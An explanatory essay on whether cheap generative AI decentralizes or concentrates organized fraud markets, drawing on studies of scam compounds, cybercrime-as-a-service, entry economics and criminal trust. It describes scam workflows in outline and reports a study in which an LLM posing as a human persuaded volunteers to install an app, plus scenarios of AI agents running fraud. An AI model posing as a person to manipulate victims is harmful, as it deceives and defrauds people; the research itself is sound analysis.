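# How cheap generative AI changes organized fraud markets

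## What fraud markets sell and what AI makes cheaper

Fraud is deception for gain. Much of it depends on forgeries, which are items made to pass as something they are not, such as an essay the student did not write, a research paper reporting experiments nobody ran, a counterfeit passport, or the profile of a person who does not exist. Fraud markets consist of the people who make, sell, broker or buy these forgeries, and those who trade in the stolen data, messaging accounts or money laundering that a fraud needs to make money.

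Fraud causes large losses, though nobody knows the total well. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* puts losses at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's annual survey of online crime, describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organized crime.

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to use generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech or video on request. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent essay or a friendly message in seconds for almost nothing. The cost of making many forgeries has therefore collapsed. How much this matters depends on how much of a fraud's total cost went into making the forgery, which in most frauds is one job among several.

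### Selling forgeries and running scams

In some fraud markets, customers know what they are buying. An essay mill writes assignments for students to submit as their own. A paper mill sells fabricated research papers or a place on the list of authors, and a document forger sells fake passports or payslips. Customers use these products to deceive an institution. A product is worth very little if it cannot get past the institution's gatekeeper, which is the person or system that checks it, such as an examiner, a journal editor or a bank's identity check.

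Scams have no satisfied customer. *ScamGPT*, a 2025 primer on AI and fraud by Swartz, Marwick and Larson, defines a scam as a fraud whose victim willingly sends money or hands over personal information. Some scams target many people at once. In 2023, faked videos of Elon Musk promoted a trading platform called Quantum AI on Facebook, and the people who "invested" saw invented balances they could never withdraw. Other scams have a single target. An employee of the British design firm Arup joined a video call with what looked and sounded like his company's executives, and on their instructions transferred HK$200 million, about $25 million, in 15 payments.

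Cheap forgery should affect the two trades differently. Generative AI cuts an essay mill's costs, but it can also take away the mill's customers, because a student with a chatbot may no longer need the mill. Scam operators do not face this risk, because their victims are not looking for fakes that they could make themselves. The trades still overlap, because scam operators buy from forgers.

### One fraud from start to finish

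Romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, can involve many different jobs in a single fraud. Much of it comes from scam compounds, guarded sites in Southeast Asia where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams for criminal companies. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level workers who had survived trafficking; 30 held higher positions, including managers and money launderers.

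The company first forges a persona and an investment site. One worker played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men would not ask about its details. A trafficking victim held in Cambodia had heard from his team leader that a replica investment site, including source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. To deliver the scam, workers register social media accounts with bought identities, at $70 to $100 each, and send out "wrong number" texts and similar openers in bulk. They get around the platforms' safeguards by coaxing promising targets onto encrypted messaging apps.

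Persuasion takes far longer. In the first conversations, the worker collects the target's age, job, family background and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who seems poor or doubtful. The worker chats daily with the rest for weeks or months. Once the victim trusts the persona, a senior operator takes over, steers the victim to the fake platform and often allows a small withdrawal to make the profits look real. The team then demands more money and blocks withdrawals with invented fees and frozen accounts. The last step is cash-out, in which the offenders move the proceeds through long chains of transactions so that they can spend the money safely.

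Gressel and colleagues used staffing data and floor plans to map one Myanmar division of about 300 people, where 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust. The other 13% handled extraction, management, laundering and the technical systems. Other divisions may differ, but most of the payroll probably goes to conversation. The forged website costs less than a few of the bought identities.

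The process is shorter for a fabricated research paper. Someone writes it, submits it and gets it past an editor and reviewers, and the paper mill collects its fee from a willing buyer, so nobody has to spend months courting a victim.

Researchers divide the sequence in various ways. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), which draws on British fraud law and past incidents, uses six stages. It places planning and reconnaissance before the falsification, and evasion and scaling after the victim has been engaged. Whichever division is used, the step in shortest supply is the bottleneck that limits how much fraud criminals can complete, so making another step cheaper leaves the total roughly the same.

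### Buying the steps from specialists

A compound does most of these jobs in-house. Elsewhere, separate specialists sell them to one another, an arrangement that took decades to develop. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) begins its history in the 1980s, when a small number of skilled enthusiasts built their own tools for breaking into computers. Later a market in ready-made tools appeared. The tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help configuring them. Eventually the producers found that they could make more money by running the tools themselves and charging for access. This is cybercrime as a service, which means renting out a step of a crime to people who could not do it themselves.

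Collier, Clayton and colleagues write in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that criminals no longer need to send their own spam or build their own botnet (a network of hijacked computers), because they can pay others to do so. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the same line of research, describes a skill barrier reduced "to near zero". If that is right, newcomers could already buy much of what they lacked before chatbots arrived, so an AI that supplies missing skills adds less than it appears to.

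In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues describe a spammer who wants to sell knock-off handbags on Twitter. He buys fake accounts in bulk. The account seller pays for proxy connections that hide where the sign-ups come from, for workers who solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and for foreign SIM cards that receive verification texts. Other people supply the web address and the hosting. A sales organization takes the order, charges the shopper's card, arranges delivery from the factory and pays the spammer a commission. None of the payments in this example is for writing. The paper calls the point where outside money comes in a profit center, and the paid helpers support centers. Support centers cannot survive unless some profit center eventually pays.

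*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. The marketplaces offered something for most steps of the common cybercrimes, but the choice was narrow and sales were often modest. Cash-out services had the most listings and the largest revenue.

Their explanation for the gaps comes from transaction cost economics, the theory of when firms make something themselves and when they buy it. Strangers can safely trade interchangeable goods because a cheated buyer can go to another seller. Custom work requires trust, so it moves to invitation-only circles or stays in-house. Cash-out leads in these figures, which fits the idea that it is the scarce step but does not prove it, because a service can also top the sales list by being easy to package. The trade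 has since shifted, with Europol reporting that large general marketplaces are shrinking while smaller platforms specialize, some of them in fraud supplies such as bank accounts, stolen card data and tools for defeating one-time passwords.

### Where the savings fall

Generative AI cuts costs most in making the forgery. Swartz and colleagues write that it can produce fluent writing, translations, program code, photographs and video of events that never happened, and copies of a person's voice from a few minutes of audio. An essay or research paper is almost entirely text and figures, so AI can reduce nearly all of its production cost, while a forged physical passport still requires materials and printing.

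How much labor an LLM can save on persuasion depends on how much conversation the fraud requires. *Victim as a Service* (2025) sorts scams on this basis. Scammers send fake lottery notices automatically and may need hardly any individual labor before the victim pays, so an LLM can save little there. A bogus technical-support call requires a conversation, but rarely one that lasts more than a few days. Trust-building scams run for weeks or months, so an LLM could save a great deal of labor on them.

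To test whether an LLM can do a scammer's courting, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one an LLM posing as human. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The LLM persuaded 46% of them, and the human partners 18%. The group was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were people from a university with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The result is good evidence that a model can carry on the conversation, but much weaker evidence that it outdoes a professional. Insiders told the same researchers that trafficked labor still cost less than access to the models, though falling AI prices could reverse that.

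AI reduces part of the cost of delivering messages. Filters often catch mass messages by their repeated wording, and Hughes and colleagues expect that method to weaken as AI makes every message different. But the sender still needs an account, which requires a phone number and a connection that does not look suspicious. AI also makes it easier to fool gatekeepers that judge how a text reads, but not those that check a name against a bank's or a university's own records.

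Cash-out has changed least. It requires accounts that will accept the money and people prepared to move it, and a text generator can't supply either. Insiders in the compounds described the final extraction and the laundering as too critical to automate. Similarly, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found that talk of AI on the darknet forum Dread was concentrated in the hacking section, with almost none where users discuss banks and laundering.

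### Concentration, volume and form

A fraud market's concentration, volume and form can each change without the others. Concentration is the share of activity or revenue that the largest operators hold, and the market decentralizes when that share falls. Volume is the amount of fraud that takes place. Form covers the methods, the targets and who performs each step. Newcomers might enter a market and only divide the same victims among themselves, which is called saturation. Concentration would then fall while volume stayed the same. If essay mills closed and students cheated just as often with a chatbot, only the form would change.

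Measuring concentration in a fraud market would require every operator's revenue. Researchers could then calculate the share earned by the top ten, or a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all operators earn the same and approaches 1 when one earns everything. Because criminals don't publish their revenue, researchers rely on traces such as forum posts and marketplace listings. Thomas and colleagues warn that cautious criminals avoid forums, and that groups which do everything in-house leave little there to observe. Forum data will therefore tend to miss the large integrated organizations, and can make a market look less concentrated than it is.

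The volume of fraud can be measured in attempts, completed frauds, victims or money lost. Cheap text could double the number of messages without adding a single victim. Measuring the form of fraud requires breaking down cases by method, target and supplier, using the same categories every year.

The figures that reach the news are reported losses, seizures and detected forgeries, and each covers only part of the fraud that takes place. Reported losses omit victims who stay silent, and the totals depend heavily on what the estimator counts. INTERPOL, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, cites significant under-reporting and calls its $442 billion figure for 2025 "one estimate". Swartz and colleagues give $43.6 billion for consumer scams worldwide in 2023. The two figures cover different things, so they don't show a tenfold rise. Loss figures also omit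 essay mills and paper mills almost entirely, because buyers get what they ordered and have no reason to complain.

How much police seize depends on their effort as much as on the amount of crime. When European police closed the drug marketplace Archetyp in June 2025, they seized assets worth €7.8 million, about 3% of the at least €250 million in trade the site had handled since 2020. Some of the difference had presumably been spent or resold long before, so the 3% doesn't measure how much of the available assets police caught, but it does show that seizures are a poor guide to a market's size.

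The number of detected forgeries equals the number made times the share caught, and both are unknown. If paper mills place 1,000 fabricated papers and journals catch 10% of them, the count is 100. If AI then doubles the output to 2,000 but better writing cuts the catch rate to 4%, the count drops to 80 even though fraud has doubled. Conversely, a new detection tool could raise the count even while fraud declines.

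There are three competing views of how cheap forgery affects fraud markets. The first is that it removes the need for the skill and labor that kept people out, so fraud spreads to more and smaller operators. The second is that large organizations gain most, because they already have the victims' data, accounts and laundering channels needed to turn cheap messages into money. The third is that forgery was rarely the constraint, so making it cheaper changes little as long as it stays just as hard to deliver forgeries, get them accepted and cash out the proceeds.

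## The case that fraud opens to small operators

If an LLM can hold a romance scam's long conversations in any language for the price of a subscription, one person might run a fraud that used to require a staff. On this view, people who could never have afforded that staff can enter the market, and the largest operators lose market share to them.

### Warnings of lower barriers

Police agencies have adopted the first half of this argument. Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), which draws on thousands of investigations, states that generative AI models have "drastically reduced the barriers to entry for digital crimes". Criminals can now write to victims in many languages, clone voices and fake live video with tools that require no particular technical skill. Europol also raises the possibility of "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks" if fully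 autonomous AI arrives.

Europol repeats the warning in its 2026 survey of online crime and expects an "autonomous digital workforce" to replace labor-intensive fraud operations. The survey is inconsistent about how far this has gone. In the fraud chapter, Europol describes agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out a series of tasks on their own) as still developing, but in the closing outlook it writes that criminals have already begun to run entire workflows with these systems.

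The boldest wording comes from a 2026 publication by UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. Janus, in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, writes that sophisticated campaigns are becoming accessible to "pretty much anyone - no skills required, just foul intentions". Janus works for a company that sells security for AI systems, so has some interest in the threat looking large. The chapter's cases include a faked video meeting with the chief executive of the advertising group WPP, which staff recognized as fake, and a French woman who paid over a million dollars to scammers posing as a famous actor. These cases are evidence that criminals use faked people against both companies and individuals, but Janus does not report how many people worked on either fraud, so they are not evidence about small operators.

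Other versions of the claim have the same gap. According to Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025), which relies on interviews with futurists, "small crews" can now run schemes that once took the resources of a state. But the article's most recent case is a hacking campaign by a Chinese state-backed group. *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence* (Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a study for an EU-funded program on organized crime in Latin America and Europe, lists what people without advanced skills can now do, such as automating personalized phishing and creating false identities. It adds that these practices are "not limited to isolated actors" and that structured criminal organizations are industrializing them.

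None of these sources includes a count of new entrants. They give good reason to think that some kinds of fraud have become easier to start, but a lower barrier does not by itself favor small operators. Europol already warned of lower barriers in 2014, when the cause was cybercrime as a service. Help Net Security's *The Crime-as-a-Service business model* reports that the newcomers who could then buy the skills they lacked included traditional organized crime groups.

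A year later Europol forecast the change in market structure as well. Its report *Exploring tomorrow's organised crime* predicted that hierarchical groups would decline and give way to "individual criminal entrepreneurs, who come together on a project basis", according to a passage reproduced by the monitoring group Statewatch. A decade later, the networks in Europol's 2025 assessment range from small to large, tend to have strong leaders, and usually control the main part of their criminal process from end to end, including the laundering. Many have been active for more than ten years. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because Europol mostly supports large cross-border investigations and may never hear of a lone fraudster.

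### Why illegal firms stay small

Better support for the view comes from research that long predates generative AI. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American policy was based on the belief that the Mafia controlled the major illegal markets through violence and political connections. The economist Peter Reuter tested this belief for bookmaking, loansharking and "numbers" (an illegal lottery), using police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and criminal informants. His book *Disorganized Crime* (1983) rejects it. Suppressing competitors was too costly, so the trades consisted of small enterprises, "many of them marginal and ephemeral".

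Reuter (1983), in *Organization of Illegal Markets*, attributed this small size to illegality itself. An illegal firm has no audited accounts to show a lender, so it must usually grow out of its own profits. It can't go to court if a supplier or partner cheats it. Advertising would attract police as well as customers, and each additional employee could inform on it.

A scammer who works alone and wants to run five times as many conversations could hire four people. He would have to pay them before any victim paid him. They could steal the takings or leave with the list of promising targets, and each would know enough to testify against him. If he rents an LLM instead, he can run more conversations without adding anyone who could betray him. Cheap AI labor is therefore worth more to an illegal firm than to a legal one with the same wage bill, because it removes the risk of betrayal as well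 as the cost of wages.

Using a commercial chatbot still carries risk for a fraudster, because the company that runs it can close the account and keep a record of what the user typed. Hughes and colleagues point out that police could also use the chatbots to monitor offenders. Running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on private hardware avoids these risks but takes some skill and money.

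Reuter's reasoning also helps explain the scam compounds, even though they can hold hundreds of workers. Trafficked workers cannot easily leave or talk to the police, so guards and captivity can partly replace the contracts that a legal employer relies on. If software did the chatting, an operator would need far fewer guards and captive workers, and a rival with neither could compete. This is perhaps the best reason to expect AI to help small operators in particular.

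But supporters of this view tend to overlook that if illegal firms stay small because hiring is dangerous, a technology that replaces hiring also removes a limit on growth. A scammer with an LLM could run a thousand conversations as easily as fifty, and might take the victims who used to support ten small crews. He would still be a lone operator, but the market would be more concentrated. For the market to decentralize, AI has to make entry cheaper by more than it increases the amount of fraud one successful operator can handle.

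Ease of entry might even encourage hierarchy. Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, argue that criminals in industries that are easy to enter have the most to gain from collusion, because open competition would erode their returns. These criminals build hierarchies to enforce collusion, accepting the risk that a boss may cheat the members. Where entry is hard, criminals gain less from collusion, so a flat organization suits them better. Applied to fraud, this would mean that an influx of AI-equipped newcomers gives established groups a reason to organize against them. But those groups would need some way to punish outsiders. A gang can threaten a rival bookmaker in its own neighborhood much more easily than an anonymous scammer on another continent, so Reuter's point about the cost of suppressing competition probably applies even more strongly online.

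His argument applies less to forgers who work openly. Where the law does not forbid essay mills, they can advertise, hire and sign contracts much as other small companies do, so illegality does little to keep them small.

### The gang in a box

Hughes and colleagues describe how a lone operator might run a cybercrime business if AI agents matured. They call this scenario the Stand-Alone Complex, after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, in which waves of crime seem to emerge from nowhere. Developers would package an existing cybercrime business into a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and might sell it on forums as a source of passive income. One person would buy it, and semi-autonomous software would do most of what a gang's members do now.

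This differs from cybercrime as a service in who coordinates the rented steps. Someone who rents phishing pages from one supplier and stolen accounts from another still has to replace the accounts when a platform closes them, deal with customers and move the money. Hughes and colleagues consider this dull logistical work a key barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses, and technical skill fairly marginal. If they are right, a lone operator gains little from an AI that writes better phishing emails but might gain a great deal from one that can manage twenty suppliers and accounts.

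They present the Stand-Alone Complex as the upper limit of what might happen and state that it is "not intended as a prediction". It is meant to draw attention to early signs of large-scale automation. The scenario still involves some human labor, because improvised tools break down and the police and technology companies keep changing their defenses. As automated gangs multiplied, they would also compete more fiercely for the same supply of hijacked computers, servers, hosting and payment channels, which many kinds of cybercrime depend on.

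Hughes and colleagues call the lower-limit scenario Vibercrime, after "vibe coding", the practice of having an AI write software from plain-language requests. In this scenario, AI helps more beginners get past the skill barrier, and they produce a glut of poor services that run on code they do not understand. Skilled offenders become somewhat more productive and may need fewer staff. The business models and the division of labor stay roughly the same.

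The number of newcomers can therefore grow without transforming the market. Hughes and colleagues don't assume in either scenario that every newcomer makes a living, and they found little sign in underground forums up to mid-2026 that AI had lowered the skill barrier at all.

### A model of free entry

*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) offers a simple way to think about how many newcomers would enter fraud and how much they would take. The paper is about legitimate apps, which AI coding tools have made very cheap to build. Catovic argues that this will not, for the most part, produce many more successful companies, because users have limited attention.

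In the model, *A* is the total attention and *p* is the money a producer earns from each unit of it, so *pA* is the total revenue available. Each of the *B* entrants pays a fixed cost *k* to enter. Customers can also stay with an established product or use nothing, and *z* measures how strongly this outside option attracts customers, counted in entrants. If *z* is 20, the outside option attracts them as strongly as 20 entrants would.

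When all entrants are equally good, each one earns *pA* / (*B* + *z*). People keep entering as long as this is more than *k*. Entry stops when the two are equal, which gives

*B* = *pA* / *k* − *z*.

Suppose fraudsters can win $1,000,000 a year in a market and *z* is 20. The outside option then consists of established operators, who could take the money instead, and people who never hand any over.

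| Entry cost (*k*) | Entrants (*B*) | Revenue per entrant | Entrants' total take | Left to the outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | none | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $10,000 | 80 | $10,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| $1,000 | 980 | $1,000 | $980,000 | $20,000 |

At an entry cost of $50,000, no operator can break even. When the cost falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the number of operators rises from 80 to 980, but their total take rises by only a little over a fifth. The total can never exceed $1,000,000, however cheap entry becomes. Operators who enter after the first 80 mostly divide money that others were already collecting.

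At either entry cost, the average entrant earns back only what it paid to enter and makes no profit. A larger pool would not change this. If the pool doubled to $2,000,000 while entry still cost $1,000, there would be 1,980 operators, each still earning $1,000. Catovic derives this as a general result and uses it to argue against the hope that cheap tools will spread prosperity among software builders. Applied to fraud, the result suggests that many people would take part and each would earn very little.

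Fraud grew by 22.5% in this example if the additional $180,000 is money that people would otherwise have kept. If the newcomers took it from established operators, victims lost no more than before and the market merely decentralized. The equation does not distinguish these cases because *z* includes both alternatives. In the trade in forged essays, *z* would also include students who make their own with a chatbot, so AI could raise *z* while lowering *k*.

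### What the analogy assumes

Catovic's model describes an app store, so applying it to fraud is an analogy. The analogy holds only if the pool of revenue is fixed and operators have equal access to every step of the fraud other than the one AI has made cheaper.

The pool may well change size. AI lets scammers write in languages they do not speak, which could bring in victims nobody was reaching. If the pool grew to $1,500,000 as the entry cost fell to $1,000, there would be 1,480 operators taking $1,480,000, nearly the whole pool. But a flood of fake messages could also make people more suspicious. If the pool shrank to $700,000, there would be 680 operators, more than eight times the original 80, but together they would take $680,000, less than the original 80 took.

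Equal access is the harder assumption to justify. The entry cost *k* covers everything a newcomer needs, including accounts, phone numbers and a way to launder the proceeds. A drop from $10,000 to $1,000 is plausible only if nearly all of the original cost paid for work that AI can now do. Suppose forging the messages and the website accounted for $2,000 of the $10,000, and AI made that work free. The entry cost would fall to $8,000, and the number of operators would rise from 80 to 105 instead of 980.

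Rental markets make equal access more plausible. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who, according to Europol, had run at least 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that hold many phone cards and send messages or calls through them. The boxes operated 40,000 SIM cards, with numbers registered to people from over 80 countries, and the service had been used to create more than 49 million online accounts. A lone scammer could in principle rent a number from such a service, just as a large gang could. But customers lose their supply when the police arrest the supplier. Europol reports that some fraud networks now run their own servers, partly to keep investigators away from their data, which a beginner with $1,000 cannot do.

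The model probably understates the effect of a lower entry cost because it assumes that anyone who would break even has the money to start. Reuter's illegal entrepreneurs cannot easily borrow, so at $10,000 some people who could run a profitable fraud stay out because they lack the savings. A fall to $1,000 would let them in, and existing operators would lose the profits they had made from the shortage of rivals.

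The equation also assumes that all operators are equally good, so concentration in the example falls automatically as their number grows. Any ten of 80 equal firms hold 12.5% of the entrants' revenue, and any ten of 980 hold about 1%. Catovic drops this assumption in an extension where quality varies and attention tends to flow to products that already have it. The extension was simulated with 1,000 producers under two conditions, with entry equally open in both. When existing popularity had no influence, the top 1% of producers held 4.8% of the attention going to entrants. When attention flowed in proportion to existing popularity, they held 62.7%, and the typical producer received about 4% of the average.

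How far this applies depends on the type of fraud. A seller of forged documents can build a reputation among buyers, so that each satisfied customer makes the next sale easier. This feedback is weaker in scams, because victims don't choose a scammer for being popular. Scam operators can still get ahead by spending what they took from earlier victims on more advertising, more accounts and better data about whom to approach next.

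## The case that large organizations gain most

AI could bring many more people into fraud and still leave most of the money with a few large organizations. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, argue that this will happen to cybercrime generally. Their article is a position paper in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. They accept that AI reduces the skill a beginner needs but expect most beginners to become customers of a few big suppliers.

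### Bringing the work in-house

Garg and Dev start from the original transaction cost theory, which the economist Ronald Coase published in 1937 to explain why firms hire employees instead of buying everything on the market. Garg and Dev suggest that criminals likewise formed organizations and specialized when better defenses made cybercrime harder.

Their main example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One supplier provides the means to send phishing emails, another the malware, and a third the help desk that answers victims' questions. If one of them does a bad job, the whole operation suffers, and Garg and Dev reason that each additional supplier makes this more likely. So the organizer has a reason to take over some of the suppliers' work, which economists call vertical integration. This used to require recruiting a specialist for each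 job. Garg and Dev expect LLMs to do some of these jobs, such as customer support, much as computers reduced the demand for typists.

Once several organizations each sell a complete product, they compete on reliability. Buyers choose the best product, and weaker sellers leave the market or join stronger ones (horizontal integration). Garg and Dev think a small number of "mobs" could end up selling a full range of AI-based tools and infrastructure, while most groups remain "gangs" that buy from them. Measured concentration would then depend on which revenue researchers looked at, because thousands of small gangs might share the money taken from victims while a handful of mobs earned most of the money spent on tools.

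Older research on traditional crime distinguishes gangs, which have one leader and commit a narrow range of crimes, from mobs, which commit a wider range and have several leaders, so they can survive the loss of any one. *Computer-Supported Cooperative Crime* (Garg, Afroz and colleagues, 2015) applied this distinction to leaked private messages from three underground forums active between 2005 and 2010, using software to group members who wrote to one another unusually often. The paper reported that the smaller groups had 100 to 230 members, close to the number of relationships one person can maintain, and that the larger ones could have thousands.

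The size limit is less strict than it sounds, since 13 of the 18 clusters on one forum, BlackhatWorld, had fewer than 100 members. More importantly, people who exchange messages on a forum may be buyers and sellers, or rivals. The largest cluster had 2,348 members, but the data contain no sign that they worked for one organization. The study is evidence that criminals' contacts form large and small clusters, but not that mobs exist as companies with a range of products.

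### What the reliability models support

The reasoning about reliability comes from *System Reliability and Free Riding*, in which the economist Hal Varian asks how much effort people will put into a computer system they all depend on. He illustrates three cases with a city's defenses. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

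Suppose person *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and receives *vᵢ* if the system works. *P* is the probability that it works. With *n* people and a weakest link, each person's expected payoff is

*P*(min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*)) *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*.

Nobody works harder than the least diligent person, because the extra effort would not raise the minimum. At best, everyone makes the effort that suits the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost.

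When people differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone with little reason to try. If one supplier in ten is careless, a chain of two has a 19% chance of including at least one careless supplier, and a chain of five has a 41% chance. But Varian also shows that when everyone is identical, the number of people makes no difference. A shorter chain therefore helps a criminal only if it replaces a weak supplier with something better. A group that replaces a competent malware author with AI-written code it cannot check may end up with a worse product, even though its chain is shorter.

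The best-shot case gives Garg and Dev less support. In Varian's model, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the others free ride, enjoying the working system without contributing. Rival malware sellers, by contrast, earn nothing from the winner's success. They leave the market only if buyers desert them, and Varian's model has no buyers. Garg and Dev fill this gap by assuming that buyers know how reliable each seller is and that competing products cost the same.

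Prices are unlikely to be equal if AI makes poor products very cheap. Suppose a reliable phishing kit costs $500 and works 90% of the time, while a poor one costs $100 and works 60% of the time. A buyer who would earn $1,000 from a working kit can expect a profit of $400 with the reliable kit and $500 with the poor one. If a working kit would earn $5,000, the reliable kit is better, with an expected profit of $4,000 against $2,900. Cheap sellers could therefore keep the customers who run small frauds even if everyone running larger ones went to the leading supplier.

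### Cheats and the value of a known name

The assumption that buyers can judge reliability is harder to defend. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) examines the trade in stolen card numbers and similar goods on IRC, an early chat network. "Rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing of value, were everywhere on these channels. Herley and Florêncio call the trade a market for lemons, after the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. In his analysis, buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars stay away and the average gets worse.

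Herley and Florêncio describe the losses to rippers as a tax on every transaction and illustrate how high it might be. In their example, a card number sells for $3.50, a genuine one yields $35 in fraud, and buyers insist on doubling their money. The price makes sense only if 80% of the cards on sale are worthless. Of the $3,500 that buyers spend on 1,000 cards, rippers take $2,800 and honest sellers $700. The real rate is unknown, because none of the market studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

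Criminals can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore infer a two-tier economy, in which organized groups make most of the profit and newcomers trade with strangers who rob them. A newcomer with only common skills has little chance of moving up, because an established group has no reason to share its profits for skills it can easily get elsewhere. On this reasoning, AI would let more people into the lower tier and make that tier harder to leave, because it would make more skills common.

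Another of their examples suggests how fake offers could stop trade. Sellers pay $1.00 to acquire a card number, buyers make $1.50 from it on average, and the price is $1.25. If someone then offers an equal number of worthless cards, the average value falls to $0.75, which is less than the sellers' cost. Trade stops even though genuine sellers and willing buyers remain. With generative AI, a cheat can produce convincing samples, screenshots and customer reviews in bulk. Buyers would probably return to sellers they already know. Established suppliers would then gain because buyers cannot judge quality, whereas Garg and Dev reach a similar result by assuming that buyers can. The effect should be strongest for goods such as stolen accounts, which a buyer cannot test before paying, and weaker for a forged document that the buyer can inspect.

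A trusted name takes a long time to build. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) explains how criminals build one, using almost 250 interviews conducted in 20 countries for his 2018 book *Industry of Anonymity*. Most of the interviewees were police or security professionals, and 20 were former cybercriminals. Criminals used to trade in IRC channels, which kept no record of conversations. Around 2000, forums that preserved old posts began to replace these channels, so a seller's nickname could acquire a history. Administrators added ratings, bans and hearings for disputes. For a fee of about 3% to 5%, a respected member would hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrived. One interviewee compared deliberate cheating by one of these middlemen to a "nuclear explosion", and members often needed years to earn enough trust for the role.

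Darkode, a closed forum that police shut down in 2015 after seven years, shows how much influence a few trusted people can have. New members generally needed an existing member to vouch for them. In a sample of 344 applications that Lusthaus cites, the forum's four administrators had issued 38% of the invitations. A well-known criminal who used the name J.P. Morgan broke some of the published rules when he joined, but got in because of his reputation elsewhere. An unknown applicant with an excellent AI-written introduction would still have needed a sponsor or, without one, an interview.

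However, these arrangements do not always favor large organizations. A small operator who can pay 5% to trade safely with a stranger has less need to bring the work in-house. In Coase's terms, escrow lowers transaction costs, which should keep firms smaller. Brokers may then hold the power while sellers remain small and numerous.

A collapse of trust can also make criminal groups shrink. In the mid-2000s the FBI agent Keith Mularski infiltrated DarkMarket, a leading English-language forum, and became one of its administrators. After the arrests, Lusthaus reports, many experienced criminals left the big forums for smaller, closed circles. Such a circle might have a few dozen members, or fewer than ten if the group does nearly everything itself. If AI-generated fakes ruined the open markets, criminals could split into many small groups of old acquaintances. Beginners would struggle to get in,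 but no single group would necessarily dominate.

### Whether the scarce assets reward size

AI can replace a malware author for a newcomer as well as for a large group. Large groups therefore gain more only if whatever remains scarce costs less per fraud as an operator grows.

Reputation fits this description well. It takes years to earn, but a trusted seller can use it for the thousandth sale at almost no extra cost. Protection from corrupt officials may work similarly, if a bribe that covers one office costs about the same whether it runs ten frauds or a thousand. Lusthaus finds that some of the largest and most entrenched cybercrime organizations have a physical presence and look much like small technology firms, and scam compounds also depend on a fixed site. Phone numbers and social media accounts offer less advantage, because their total cost rises roughly in proportion to the number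 bought. Laundering may or may not favor large organizations. An in-house network is expensive to set up and becomes cheaper per dollar laundered with use, but an outside launderer who takes a percentage charges small customers only for what they need.

The theory Garg and Dev borrow from Coase can also predict outsourcing instead of vertical integration. Van Wegberg, Klievink and van Eeten (2017), in *Discerning Novel Value Chains in Financial Malware*, apply a later version of the theory to malware that steals from bank accounts. They argue that criminals will tend to outsource routine tasks, such as spreading malware through a rented botnet, and do unusual ones themselves, such as tailoring an attack to one bank employee.

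If AI made tailored attacks a routine service, more criminals would buy them from outside. Ransomware groups could outsource customer support too, with one specialist running a well-tuned system for dozens of them. AI lowers the cost of both doing a job in-house and selling it as a service, and firms will bring the job in-house only if the in-house cost falls further. Garg and Dev give no reason to expect this across all the steps of a fraud. The endpoint they describe, in which most gangs buy from mobs, requires most groups to keep outsourcing.

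Size also has disadvantages that AI does not remove. AI can reduce the number of employees who might inform on the boss, the danger Reuter emphasized, but a large supplier's hundreds of customers still know its name and how to reach it.

### Evidence that would support or weaken the prediction

Garg and Dev describe their conclusions as initial and plan to test them with experiments and formal models. They present no data on whether criminal groups have integrated since LLMs appeared.

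| What to measure | Evidence for the prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers per operation | Large groups stop buying malware, translation or support and do the work themselves | Groups keep buying these services, or start buying AI versions of them |
| Market share | The largest suppliers' share of revenue rises as newcomers arrive | Their share stays level or falls |
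| Life of brands | Leading names last longer and sell a wider range | New names regularly displace the old ones |

To show that large organizations gain most, researchers would need to know the size of the groups that had stopped buying from suppliers. A fall in the number of suppliers would not be enough by itself, because a lone operator who used AI to do a gang's work would also buy less from others.

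A high market share would not be enough to suggest an effect of AI either, because the few broad suppliers that Garg and Dev predict resemble sellers who existed before ChatGPT. Delta, a publication of Delft University of Technology, describes 2020 research that found a small number of professional vendors generated most of the cybercrime turnover on anonymous online markets and sold a wide range of products. Only a rise in market share from that level would point to AI.

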